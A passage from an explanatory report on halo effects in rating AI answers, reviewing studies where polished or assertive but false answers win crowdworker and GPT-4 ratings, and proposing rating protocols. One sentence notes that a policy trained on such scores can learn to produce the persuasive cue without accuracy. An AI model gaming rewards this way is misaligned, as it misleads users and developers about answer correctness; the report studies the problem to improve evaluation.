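The size of the effect depends on the answers the experimenter writes. Obvious errors make the effect of truth look larger, and extravagant prose makes the effect of polish look larger. A developer therefore cannot treat an effect of 0.45 from one experiment as a constant and subtract it from other data. The test also cannot show how often polished answers are right in practice, because the experimenter made half of them right.

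### Residual halo

A developer who already has a large dataset can't rewrite its answers. Researchers in educational testing have long had the same problem with exam essays, and look for halo in the parts of the scores that a statistical model fails to predict. The usual choice is a many-facet Rasch model, which assumes that a score depends on the quality of the answer, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the dimension. In a simple version, the model predicts how likely a rater is to give a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1:

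log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *α* − *δ* − *τ*ₖ

*θ* is the overall quality of the answer, *α* is the rater's severity, *δ* is how hard it is to score well on that dimension, and *τ*ₖ is how hard it is to get from a score of *k* − 1 to *k*. If *θ* is 2.0, *α* is 0.7, *δ* is 0.5 and *τ*ₖ is 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.5, and a score of *k* is about 1.6 times as likely as a score of *k* − 1.

A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings. It can then use them to predict the score each rater would give each answer on each dimension, and how far actual scores should typically differ from that prediction.

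Suppose the model predicts a 3.2 for correctness, give or take 0.8, and the rater gives a 4. Her standardized residual is (4 − 3.2) / 0.8, or +1. If the model predicts a 3.4 for style, give or take 0.6, and she gives a 4 there too, that residual is also +1. She was more generous than expected on both dimensions, by the same standardized amount.

If this keeps happening, her residuals for correctness and style will be correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* measures residual halo as the average of these correlations over all pairs of dimensions. This is better than a raw correlation because the model has already removed two other reasons that scores rise and fall together. One is the overall quality of the answers, since good answers score well on everything. The other is the rater's general severity, a source of shared error that the reliability check could not rule out.

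A positive residual correlation still does not prove a halo effect, because the model gives each answer only one number for quality, and answers may differ in more than one way. If clarity and organisation go together for reasons unrelated to general quality, their residuals will be correlated even when raters judge both perfectly. Questionnaires have the same problem. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version*, a study of a nicotine dependence questionnaire, notes that correlated residuals may mean either that one response influenced another or that both questions measure something unintended.

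Zero isn't always the right baseline either. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography* quotes a rule from the psychometrician Wendy Yen that, with *n* questions and no dependence between them, the expected correlation is about −1/(*n* − 1). The value is negative because the model estimates quality from the same scores it then predicts, so scores above the prediction must be balanced by others below it. With five scores from a single rater, the baseline would be −0.25. Adding raters spreads the balancing over more scores and moves the baseline towards zero.

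Some researchers therefore compare each residual correlation with the average for the whole questionnaire. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* treats a value more than 0.2 above the average as a warning sign. This works for finding two redundant questions, but it can miss a halo, because a general impression raises the correlations between all the dimensions and so raises the average too.

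The choice of raters in the statistical model matters even more. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports residual halo between .00 and .26 for trained human essay raters when the model was fitted to their scores alone, and between .36 and .59 for the same raters when it also included scores from language models. Putting both groups in one model also reversed which group showed more halo.

The human scores were the same in both analyses. The first estimated an essay's quality only from those scores, so any impression the human raters shared counted as quality. In the second, most of the scores came from language models. Where the humans liked an essay more than the language models did, the difference probably appeared in the residuals for every dimension. A residual halo of .30 therefore has no fixed meaning, and values from separately fitted models (separate "calibrations") can't be compared.

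Like the reliability check, this method therefore cannot detect a bias that all raters share. If polished writing impresses every rater, polish becomes part of *θ* and does not appear in the residuals.

Eckes and Jin used a newer model, by Jin and Chiu, designed to identify individual raters with a halo problem. The model treats each rater as one of two types. Ordinary raters give high scores less readily on some dimensions than on others, while halo raters treat all dimensions as one general criterion. In simulated data, the model assigned more than 99% of raters to the right type. Eckes and Jin applied it to two sets of essays from a German language exam. It fitted no better than the basic model, but it identified three of the 12 raters in the second set as possible halo raters.

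The method works only if the dimensions differ in difficulty. If most answers deserve a 4 for coherence and a 2 for correctness, a rater who always gives the same score for both will stand out. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness averaged 2.87 and correctness 2.96, so a rater who copied one score into the other column would look almost normal. The model is also built to find raters who don't distinguish between dimensions at all, so it is less suited to finding someone who judges correctness separately but adds half a point for good writing.

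### Checking against experts

The remaining approach is to find out how correct the answers really are. Eckes and Jin describe Balzer and Sulsky's proposal to compare ordinary ratings with experts' ratings, on the assumption that the experts' are largely free of halo. If correctness and style correlate at .40 in the experts' ratings but at .70 in the ordinary ones, much of the difference may be due to halo, although differences in reliability could also contribute.

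A developer can also compare ordinary raters' correctness scores for plain and polished answers that experts judged equally correct. Suppose the experts gave a group of answers a 2 for correctness. If ordinary raters give the plain ones an average of 2.1 and the polished ones 2.7, the writing has probably affected their scores. Unlike the two-by-two experiment, this test uses answers the developer already has. It can also detect a halo that all the ordinary raters share.

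However, experts are expensive, and Eckes and Jin warn that experts may show halo effects too. If good writing sways the experts as much as other raters, comparing their scores won't reveal the halo. Random mistakes by the experts can also make a halo appear where there is none. Some answers that the experts score 2 deserve a 3, and if well-written answers are right more often, these underrated answers will tend to be better written than the others scored 2. Ordinary raters who correctly give them a higher score will then appear to have been swayed by the writing.

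Correctness is easier to check than most qualities of an essay because a developer can break an answer into separate claims. One person can list the claims in neutral wording, which removes most of the style, and an expert who never sees the original prose can then check each claim against a source. This method does not help with answers whose truth is disputed, and the person who lists the claims may misread a badly written answer.

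HelpSteer2's rating form offers a clue that takes less work to get. NVIDIA asked raters how confident they were in their correctness scores, and told them to choose "not confident" if they could not verify key information. If correctness scores follow style more closely for those answers than for the others, raters may have judged correctness by the writing when they couldn't check the facts. But polished writing can also make raters feel confident, so style may have influenced correctness scores most among the answers they were sure about.

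## Does giving correctness its own question stop polish from raising its score?

Giving correctness its own question probably doesn't stop polish from raising its score, at least when untrained crowdworkers do the rating. But the evidence differs between the two ways of separating correctness. The usual way is joint rating, where one person reads an answer and scores every quality on the same form. The other is separate passes, where each quality is rated as its own task, either by different raters or by the same raters at different times. Joint rating is cheaper because each rater reads the answer only once.

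### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested joint rating on answers that differed in tone. They asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. They left some requests unchanged and added one of four instructions, unseen by the raters, to the rest. The model had to answer in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", sound authoritative, persuasive and knowledgeable, use simple language, or use complex language.

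Crowdworkers then checked 1,500 of these answers for seven kinds of error, with a yes-or-no question for each. The researchers asked them to judge each kind separately and to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The two groups found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

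| Answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No extra instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the hesitant ones, but crowdworkers marked errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the flawed assertive answers, compared with 57% of the flawed hesitant ones.

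The researchers' own figures are less reliable than they look. The 300 examples were spread over five versions, about 60 each, so the 24.6% and 12.5% probably represent around 14 and six flawed answers. Hosking and colleagues also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They note that hesitant answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why those answers contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers marked more errors in them.

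Lack of time probably contributed. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on two answers and seven questions about each. Few people can check a product description against Wikipedia that quickly. This fits the weak form of the halo effect, in which people rely on an impression when they lack knowledge.

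Missing knowledge can't be the only explanation, though. Crowdworkers found repetition in 1.2% of the assertive answers and the researchers found it in 10.5%, although anyone can spot repetition by reading the answer. Crowdworkers also found that 2.6% of the assertive answers misrepresented the user's request, compared with 19.3% for the researchers, even though the request was on the crowdworkers' screen. The assertive tone either changed how crowdworkers judged what they read or made them read less carefully.

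Complex language had no such effect on how crowdworkers judged factuality. They marked about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex answers. In this experiment the crowdworkers trusted a confident tone, although confident answers contained more errors, so "polish" is too broad a word for what misleads raters.

Raters also differ in how they judge polished writing. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions rewritten by a language model. They tended to find the rewritten versions clearer, more exciting and slightly more authentic, though the model had not been asked to make them more authentic. On trustworthiness, some clearly favoured the human originals and others strongly preferred the model's versions. The study did not measure correctness, but its results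 suggest that a small average effect of polish could hide large, opposite effects on different raters.

Separate questions may still have improved the overall scores in Hosking and colleagues' data. The people who checked for errors also scored each answer overall, and in almost every case their scores tracked the marked errors more closely than scores from people who had not been asked to check for errors. The researchers call this priming. A rater who has just marked a factual error may well take it more seriously when scoring the answer overall. But the same person gave both the error marks and the overall score, so a halo effect would also make the two agree more closely.

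The experiment does not show whether asking separate questions reduces the influence of tone. Testing that would require raters to judge the same answers with and without the separate questions.

### One question or three

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, made that comparison. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that need no special expertise. Some answers were correct, some contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones, and some were true but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each kind came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Wu and Aji checked all the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaws.

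The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Raters saw two answers to a question and picked the better one or declared a tie. Pairing every kind of answer with every other, in both orders, produced 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowdworkers to judge these and 20 "experts" to judge a sample of 200. The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were good readers of English but not authorities on the questions. In the second version of the task, raters chose separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language, all on the same form.

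Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Every kind of answer starts at 1,000 points, gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses. If one kind leads another by *d* points, its expected score against it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 0 gives 0.5.

The useful comparison is between a true answer with poor presentation and a false answer with good presentation. In this table, a positive number means that the true answer was ahead of a long, fluent answer with several major factual errors:

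| True answer | Crowdworkers, overall | Crowdworkers, accuracy | Experts, overall | Experts, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally long and fluent | +66 | +26 | +270 | +217 |
| Half as long | −55 | −67 | +137 | +77 |
| Equally long but ungrammatical | −10 | −15 | +216 | +113 |

(The accuracy figures for crowdworkers put the false answer at about 1,030 points, which follows from the fact that the 12 ratings add up to 12,000.)

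Crowdworkers preferred the long false answer to the short true one, both when they chose the better answer overall and when they were asked specifically which answers were more accurate. Adding an accuracy question would therefore not have removed this preference. Wu and Aji, who use the heading "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", likewise report no significant improvement for crowdworkers.

The crowdworkers' accuracy scores also closely resemble their language scores. Grammatical mistakes lowered a long true answer's accuracy score by 41 points and its language score by 45. Major factual errors lowered accuracy by 26 points and language by 13. If raters had kept the two questions apart, grammatical mistakes would have affected mainly the language score, and factual errors mainly the accuracy score. Instead, grammatical mistakes lowered the accuracy score at least as much as major factual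 errors did.

This apparently strong halo effect may just be carelessness. Attentive readers would doubt ten cups of coffee a day without looking anything up. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice, which is hardly long enough to read two 100-word answers. Raters who skim will judge by length and fluency however many questions they have to answer, so the result is weak evidence about whether separate questions would help attentive raters.

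The experts were more careful and preferred the true answer in all three of these comparisons, even when they made a single overall choice. Presentation still affected their ratings. They rated long answers with one minor factual error above short correct ones, both overall (1,137 points against 1,029) and for accuracy (1,090 against 1,040). They even rated long answers with major errors slightly above true answers that were short and ungrammatical.

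In the table, true answers lead by less on accuracy than overall, but the difference may be chance. With 200 comparisons, each kind of answer appeared only about 33 times, so by a rough calculation each rating is uncertain by about 60 points. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra questions helped or hindered the experts.

### Separate prompts for GPT-4

Wu and Aji also used GPT-4 as a rater, with better results. However, GPT-4 judged accuracy, helpfulness and language in three independent prompts, while the crowdworkers and experts answered all three questions on one form. A simple comparison of GPT-4 with the crowdworkers therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the kind of rater and how much from the way the questions were separated.

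Fortunately, Wu and Aji also ran GPT-4 with a single prompt that asked for all three judgments at once. Its results can therefore distinguish the effect of a separate question from that of a separate pass. The table again gives the true answer's lead over the long, fluent answer with major errors:

| True answer | Overall choice | Accuracy, all three questions in one prompt | Accuracy, in its own prompt |
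|---|---|---|---|
| Equally long and fluent | +621 | +479 | +406 |
| Half as long | +235 | +341 | +364 |
| Equally long but ungrammatical | −90 | +106 | +224 |

When GPT-4 chose between answers overall, it ranked the ungrammatical true answer below the fluent false one. Asking about accuracy separately reversed that order, even in a shared prompt, and giving the accuracy question its own prompt roughly doubled the true answer's lead. The smaller leads in the first row are not a concern, because a fluent true answer beats an ungrammatical true one overall but should not beat it on accuracy, so it should lose some points on the accuracy question.

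When GPT-4 rated all the dimensions in a single prompt, other qualities still affected its accuracy ratings. It rated long answers with one minor factual error as more accurate than short answers with none. Separate prompts corrected this and roughly halved the accuracy penalty for bad grammar, from 373 points to 182. Wu and Aji suspect that dimensions influence each other when GPT-4 judges them together, even though they had told it to judge each one independently.

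Separate prompts did not entirely stop polish from affecting accuracy scores. Bad grammar still lowered them by 182 points, even though the answers were true. Factual errors also affected language scores. Major errors lowered a fluent answer's language score by 420 points, slightly more than they lowered its accuracy score. Wu and Aji's definition of language includes clarity and coherence, so absurd advice might lose some points for those, but probably not that many.

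The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, the same model the researchers had used to write the answers. But it did respond to the false statements, which the crowdworkers barely did. Asking separately about accuracy seems to help a rater who notices errors but would otherwise let length or grammar outweigh them.

### Separate passes for people

Wu and Aji did not try separate passes with people, but *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) did, in evaluating an earlier generation of text-writing systems. It used 100 outputs from each of three systems in the E2E challenge, a competition to turn structured data into sentences. For example, a system might get a restaurant's name, cuisine and price range and have to write a sentence that mentions all three.

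Three crowdworkers rated each output for informativeness (does it give all the useful information in the data?), naturalness (could a native speaker have written it?) and overall quality. Informativeness is the closest of the three to correctness, although as defined here it is mainly about completeness. In one setup, crowdworkers rated everything in a single task. In the other, each quality had its own task. On six-point scales, the correlations between the ratings were:

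| Ratings | One task | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 |

Novikova and colleagues conclude that collecting ratings separately can minimise the correlations between criteria. The fall from 0.54 to about zero is large, and the correlation also disappeared with two other rating methods, in which people scored sentences relative to a reference sentence. But naturalness and informativeness, the most relevant pair here, were only weakly correlated to begin with. Nice wording does not seem to have raised the informativeness scores much even in the single task, perhaps because raters had the data in front of them and could quickly check a short sentence against it.

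The meaning of "quality" changed most. Its scores correlated with naturalness in the single task and with informativeness in the separate tasks. Raters who had just scored the content under another heading may have used "quality" for what was left, mostly the wording. When quality was the only question, they had to count the content as part of it. But with the other two rating methods, quality correlated with informativeness even in the single task (0.48 and 0.55), so the zero correlation may be specific to the six-point scale.

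The agreement figures help to explain the correlation between naturalness and quality. In the single task, different raters hardly agreed about either (0.07 and 0.02 on the six-point scale). Two scores that are nearly all noise should not correlate at 0.54 unless they share the noise. Presumably each rater had an impression of the sentence that others did not share, and it affected both scores. Such differences between raters can be large. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* cites a study of job performance ratings that attributed about a third of the variation to the individual rater. If different people rate each attribute, one person's quirks no longer affect both scores.

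The experiment split the rating task and also hid the data from raters judging naturalness, who did not need it. Those raters therefore couldn't mark a sentence down for leaving out the price range. Hiding the data may have had more effect than splitting the task. A third setup, with separate tasks and the data still visible, would have shown how much each change mattered. Novikova and colleagues suspect that informativeness and quality stayed correlated because raters saw the data for both.

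A lower correlation also doesn't prove that the ratings became more accurate, because random ratings produce correlations of zero. On the six-point scale, agreement about naturalness was still only 0.12 in the separate task, so those ratings could hardly correlate with anything. With the method that gives the paper its name, in which people rank all the sentences against each other as they score them, agreement reached 0.42 for naturalness and 0.68 for quality. That would allow a correlation between the two of up to about 0.53, but the actual correlation was −0.04, so noise does not explain the whole drop. For informativeness, separate tasks improved agreement with two methods but reduced it from 0.93 to 0.78 on the six-point scale.

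Machine translation has had the same problem for longer. Evaluators there often score a translation for fluency (how well it reads) and adequacy (how much of the original's meaning it preserves). Novikova and colleagues cite Callison-Burch and colleagues (2007), among others, for the finding that the two scores are highly correlated when raters give them together. Some of that correlation may be real, but a fluent translation with the wrong meaning is more worrying. A rater who does not compare it with the original cannot notice the error, and a separate adequacy question will help only if it prompts her to make the comparison.

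### Faces and essays

An experiment on first impressions comes closer to isolating the effect of a separate pass, because it kept the material the same. In *Rating Traits Together or Apart* (Lavan, Turner and colleagues, 2026), 60 people rated 60 photographs of faces for seven characteristics, including attractiveness, trustworthiness, femininity and youthfulness. Thirty-two saw each face once, with all seven scales in a list. The other 28 went through the whole set seven times, rating one characteristic each time. Everyone could look at the face while rating it.

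The list raised the average correlation between characteristics and changed the direction of some correlations. In separate passes, people rated older faces as less attractive, and they rated more dominant faces as less feminine, as earlier research would suggest. With the list, both correlations became positive.

Femininity and youthfulness offer a rough check on accuracy. Half of the faces were male and their ages varied widely, so ratings of both traits should differ greatly from face to face. They did in separate passes, but in the list they bunched towards the middle of the scale. Agreement between raters was also lower in the list, at 0.69 rather than 0.97 for youthfulness and 0.86 rather than 0.99 for femininity. Here, unlike in *RankME*, there is good reason to think the less correlated ratings were also the better ones.

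Lavan and colleagues doubt that a halo effect caused this. They argue that a halo should exaggerate the relationships people normally perceive rather than reverse them. They think it more likely that people facing seven scales saved effort by giving similar scores on all of them. The labels may also have contributed, because the top of the "youthfulness" scale meant "old adult". Someone working quickly down a list could easily read that scale the wrong way round, while someone rating 60 faces in a row on it had time to get used to it. The confusing label would not explain the results for femininity, though, because that scale was not reversed in this way.

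Low effort and halo effects are different problems, but both lead raters to give the same score on several attributes, and rating each attribute in a separate pass seems to reduce both. Rating faces took 26 minutes on average with the list and 33 with seven separate passes. Answers take much longer to read than faces take to look at, so separate passes over answers would probably add far more time.

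Scoring essays, as in the Pearson data described earlier, is closer to rating answers. There too, scores for two qualities were more highly correlated when the same people scored both, but the figures don't show which set of scores was more accurate.

### What a separate pass leaves in place

Someone who rates only correctness still has to read the polished prose. For the winter question, she no longer has to score the style of the three confident paragraphs about the Earth's orbit, but their confidence may still persuade her not to check them. Novikova and colleagues could hide the data from people who rated naturalness because those people didn't need it, but a person judging whether an answer is true has to read its wording unless someone first rewrites it as a plain list of claims.

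Some of the halo may be worth keeping. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, cites Murphy and colleagues' view that controlling a halo can sometimes do more harm than good, because a general impression may be a valid guide to specific qualities. If well-written answers are right more often, a rater who can't check a claim will guess better by taking the writing into account.

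Judging correctness by style is risky in preference data. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the tone that impressed crowdworkers was associated with more errors, so it misled them. Even a cue that tracks accuracy at first may stop doing so once a developer trains a policy on the resulting scores, because the policy can learn to produce the cue without the accuracy.

The evidence supports only a narrow claim for each method. A separate question shows raters what the developer wants to know, and it can stop a rater who has noticed an error from trading it off against good writing, as it did with GPT-4. A separate pass also makes it harder for one person's general impression or laziness to determine several scores. Neither method makes raters check facts. None of these experiments compared people given a joint form with people given only the correctness question, using answers that varied independently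 in truth and polish, so the size of the benefit for people rating model answers remains a guess. A developer who can afford only one separate pass should probably use it for correctness, and spend most of the money on giving those raters enough time to look things up.

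## Which guidelines, interfaces and raters keep the scores apart?

Besides splitting the questions, a designer can reword the instructions, add examples, reorder the form, ask raters to mark specific errors instead of giving scores, or hire different raters. Researchers often judge such changes by whether raters agree more afterwards. Agreement is easier to measure than whether raters judge correctness separately from style, but it can be misleading.

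### Agreement in HelpSteer2

NVIDIA put a lot of effort into rater agreement when it collected HelpSteer2. Its contractor, Scale AI, used about 1,000 raters, compared with 200 for HelpSteer. Three people usually rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

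Here *p*ₒ is how often two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree if each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. The researchers used a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 4 counts 16 times as much as a 0 against a 1.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
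| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The improvements included clearer rules for awkward cases, such as whether coherence depends on earlier turns in a conversation. But NVIDIA also kept only the three ratings that agreed most, so we can't tell from the table how much the clearer rules helped.

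The final filter removed answers on which raters' helpfulness scores differed widely. It raised agreement on correctness almost as much as agreement on helpfulness, but barely changed agreement on complexity or verbosity. Raters who disagreed about an answer's helpfulness evidently tended to disagree about its correctness too, which fits the earlier sign that the two scales share rating errors.

All this was expensive. NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations. If three sets of scores remain for each of the 21,362 answers, the companies must have collected nearly 130,000 sets.

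### Why style scores agree less

Kappa depends on how much the answers differ as well as how consistently people rate them, so the much lower kappa for coherence than for correctness may not mean that people can't judge clear writing consistently.

In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use what they know about a user's preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Their kappa was 0, because someone who accepts everything would agree with the other person that often by chance.

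HelpSteer2 has a milder version of this problem, since coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4. Two raters typically differed by about 0.9 points on each of the five scales, by a rough calculation that treats the published scores as averages of three ratings. Raters therefore disagreed about as much on coherence as on correctness, but the answers varied less in coherence, so the disagreement hid more of the real differences between answers. A designer who wants more informative style scores should probably add some badly written answers before rewriting the coherence guidelines.

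Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting plain percentage agreement alongside kappa, which would make such cases easier to spot.

### Agreeing on the same mistake

Like the earlier reliability check, kappa doesn't detect a halo that all the raters share. Discarding ratings that disagree can make this problem worse. Suppose three people rate the fluent explanation of winter that blames the Earth's orbit. Two give it a 4 for helpfulness, and the third gives it a 1 because she looked up when the Earth is farthest from the Sun. Because these ratings are so far apart, two more people rate it, giving it a 4 and a 3. NVIDIA's rule keeps the three ratings that agree most, which are the 4s, so it would discard the only rating from someone who checked. If she often checks when others don't, Scale AI might remove her for low agreement. A reviewer could still keep her rating, but only if they noticed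 that the majority was wrong.

Filtering for agreement is a reasonable way to remove careless ratings. A developer has to compare ratings with verified answers to detect a halo effect that raters share. Elangovan and colleagues recommend an "exam set" of such answers to identify unqualified raters, and the same set could reveal a shared halo effect if it included well-written falsehoods.

### Instructions and examples

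In its HelpSteer2 definition of verbosity, NVIDIA explicitly tells raters to ignore correctness, noting that an incorrect answer "can still be succinct". A designer could add a similar line to the definition of correctness, that a well-written answer can be false. This would be easy, but there is little reason to expect it to help much. Thorndike's officers gave similar scores for different qualities despite instructions to judge them independently, and so did GPT-4 when Wu and Aji had it rate several qualities in one prompt. NVIDIA did not test whether its instructions weakened the halo effect.

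Clear definitions are more useful for deciding which score a fault should lower. Elangovan and colleagues borrow an example from earlier researchers, in which people had to say whether an image contained a dog. People were unsure whether to count wolves, toy dogs and dogs only partly in view. The earlier researchers suggest having workers find ambiguous cases first, then adding some of these to the instructions with the right labels. The same method could settle whether a misleading omission lowers correctness or helpfulness. However, the added examples make the guidelines longer, and people may need training to use long guidelines and can forget parts of them.

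Examples can show raters that two scores may differ widely. In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a user asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema, and one answer blames the condition on a tainted body and soul. It gets 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence. The contrast is helpful, but few raters would believe the answer anyway. The orbit explanation would be a better example because raters might believe it until they checked. The examples NVIDIA published with HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 also include no clumsy answer that scores high for correctness and low for coherence.

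Describing the points on a scale may improve agreement. In machine translation, *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that agreement rose when evaluators added more descriptive labels to a scale from 0 to 100. No study seems to have tested directly whether examples of polished wrong answers and clumsy right ones help raters separate correctness from style. Such examples take fairly little work, since an expert only has to write and check a few for each scale.

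### Experts and training

MultiPref allows a direct comparison of experts and crowdworkers, because two of each judged every pair of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in a relevant subject. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs on which each group agreed internally. Across all 10,461 pairs, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one counts pairs that split a group.

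Hiring experts can therefore change the data, but this doesn't show that the change is an improvement. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Jha also compared only overall preferences, so the results don't show whether experts are better at ignoring polish. The separate truthfulness choices in MultiPref would be a better way to test that.

Research on translation offers stronger evidence. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the same translations on the same scale, from 0 to 6. Another group of professionals marked individual errors instead. These are some of the average scores for translations from English into German:

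| Raters and method | Best human translation | Paraphrased human translation | Best machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.04 | 5.11 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 5.16 | 4.32 | 3.95 |
| Professionals, error points (lower is better) | 0.75 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

Crowdworkers rated the best machine translation only 0.2 points below the best human one, while professionals using the same scale rated it 1.21 points below. Crowdworkers also rated the paraphrased translation, which linguists had reworded as much as they could, below the best machine translation, but professionals rated it above. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. If so, an unusual style lowered crowdworkers' scores for largely correct translations.

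*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a similar result from an earlier project in 11 languages, where crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did on both fluency and adequacy. The crowdworkers may just have been lenient or missed errors, without letting one quality influence their score for the other.

Raters need to know the subject to judge correctness. A skilled editor may judge style well and still believe the incorrect orbit explanation. A developer can save money by hiring subject experts only for the correctness ratings.

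Training is an alternative to hiring experts. Psychologists tried warning people about common rating errors, such as halo effects, but this "rater error training" had inconsistent results. A rater who wants to avoid a halo can give each quality a different score, which lowers the correlations without making any score more accurate. *Rater training for performance appraisal*, a 1994 review by Woehr and Huffcutt, therefore treats halo and accuracy as separate outcomes.

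Frame-of-reference training instead gives raters a shared standard for each dimension, as *Beyond rating accuracy* explains. For model answers, raters could score the orbit explanation, compare their scores with an expert's and discuss why good writing doesn't raise the correctness score. Roch, Woehr and colleagues combined many studies in *Rater training revisited* (2012) and found that this training makes ratings more accurate. Most of this research is about judging people's performance at work, so the benefit for fact-checking is less certain. Raters who have learned what a 2 for correctness means still need to know the relevant facts, such as when the Earth is closest to the Sun.

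Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA gave the HelpSteer raters an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. Such a test could include some polished but wrong answers, to give raters practice in scoring correctness separately from style.

### Marking errors instead of giving scores

The professionals in the bottom row of the table used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlighted each error, chose a category such as accuracy or fluency, and rated the error's severity as major, minor or neutral. Freitag and colleagues then assigned 5 points to most major errors and 1 to most minor ones.

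This method gives separate totals for accuracy and fluency after one reading, while separate passes require a reading for each. The two totals can rank systems differently. Of the seven machine systems that translated into German, the one with the best fluency total came fourth for accuracy.

Raters can still put errors in the wrong category. One of the six professionals recorded about a third fewer accuracy points than average but more points for fluency and other faults. She may have marked some mistranslations as awkward style.

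Marking errors and having professionals score translations from 0 to 6 gave similar rankings of translation systems, but the two methods correlated at only about 0.5 on individual passages. This matters for preference data because a reward model learns from individual answers. However, Freitag and colleagues treated the error marks as their standard, so the correlation doesn't prove that the marks were more accurate.

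Raters also have to find errors before they can mark them. Kocmi and colleagues had a new group repeat MQM on some translations that an earlier group had marked. The first group found 3.37 errors per passage and the new group found 0.53, though both consisted of professionals with MQM experience. An answer may therefore have no marks only because its rater was less thorough.

They also tested a cheaper method, Error Span Annotation. Raters highlight errors, mark each one as major or minor, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. This took an average of 34 seconds per passage, compared with 49 for MQM, and it doesn't require MQM specialists, who earned twice as much per hour. But raters don't record the type of error, so their marks don't separate inaccurate passages from badly written ones. Having raters also label each error "false" or "badly written" might be a good compromise for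 model answers.

To check that raters were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. Raters using the cheaper method scored the damaged version lower 86% of the time but highlighted the damage only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM raters. If raters overlook random words or don't bother to mark them, they will surely also miss some false statements that read fluently.

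*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that ratings improved when experts revised existing error marks, whether a person or an automatic system had made them. A second reader might trust the existing marks too much, so it would be sensible to leave some known errors unmarked and check whether she finds them.

### Which question comes first?

Error Span Annotation also provides the closest thing to evidence on question order. Raters mark errors before giving an overall score, so they can see the errors when they score. Their scores ranked pairs of translation systems the same way as the earlier MQM data 94.9% of the time, more often than scores from people who had not marked errors.

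The largest disagreement was about a human translation, which ranked clearly first in the earlier MQM data but fell in the second group when people gave only a score. Most of its marked errors concerned fluency and style, so Kocmi and colleagues suggest that direct scores may be more sensitive to such faults. Looking for errors first may reduce the influence of style on the overall score. But the direct scores came from different raters in an earlier project, and the new raters had to mark errors as well as give a score, so the difference may not come from the order of the tasks. A fair test would have everyone do both tasks and change only the order.

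Adding up the raters' error marks gave worse results than using the overall scores they assigned afterwards. This is a good reason to keep an overall score even on a detailed form.

There seems to be no comparable evidence on whether raters should score correctness before style. Elangovan and colleagues warn that people rely too much on the first information they receive, so asking about style first might draw attention to the prose. Asking about correctness first adds no work, but it may help only a little because the rater has already read the answer by then. A developer could randomise the order of the questions for a few hundred answers and see whether the scores change.

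### A protocol for one answer

A developer might combine these methods to rate the orbit explanation as follows. Researchers have tested several of the methods separately, mostly on translations, but the combination is untested.

| Step | Who does it | What she sees | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim lister | Question and answer | Rewrites each factual claim in plain words |
| 2 | Subject expert | Question and list of claims | Checks each claim against a source |
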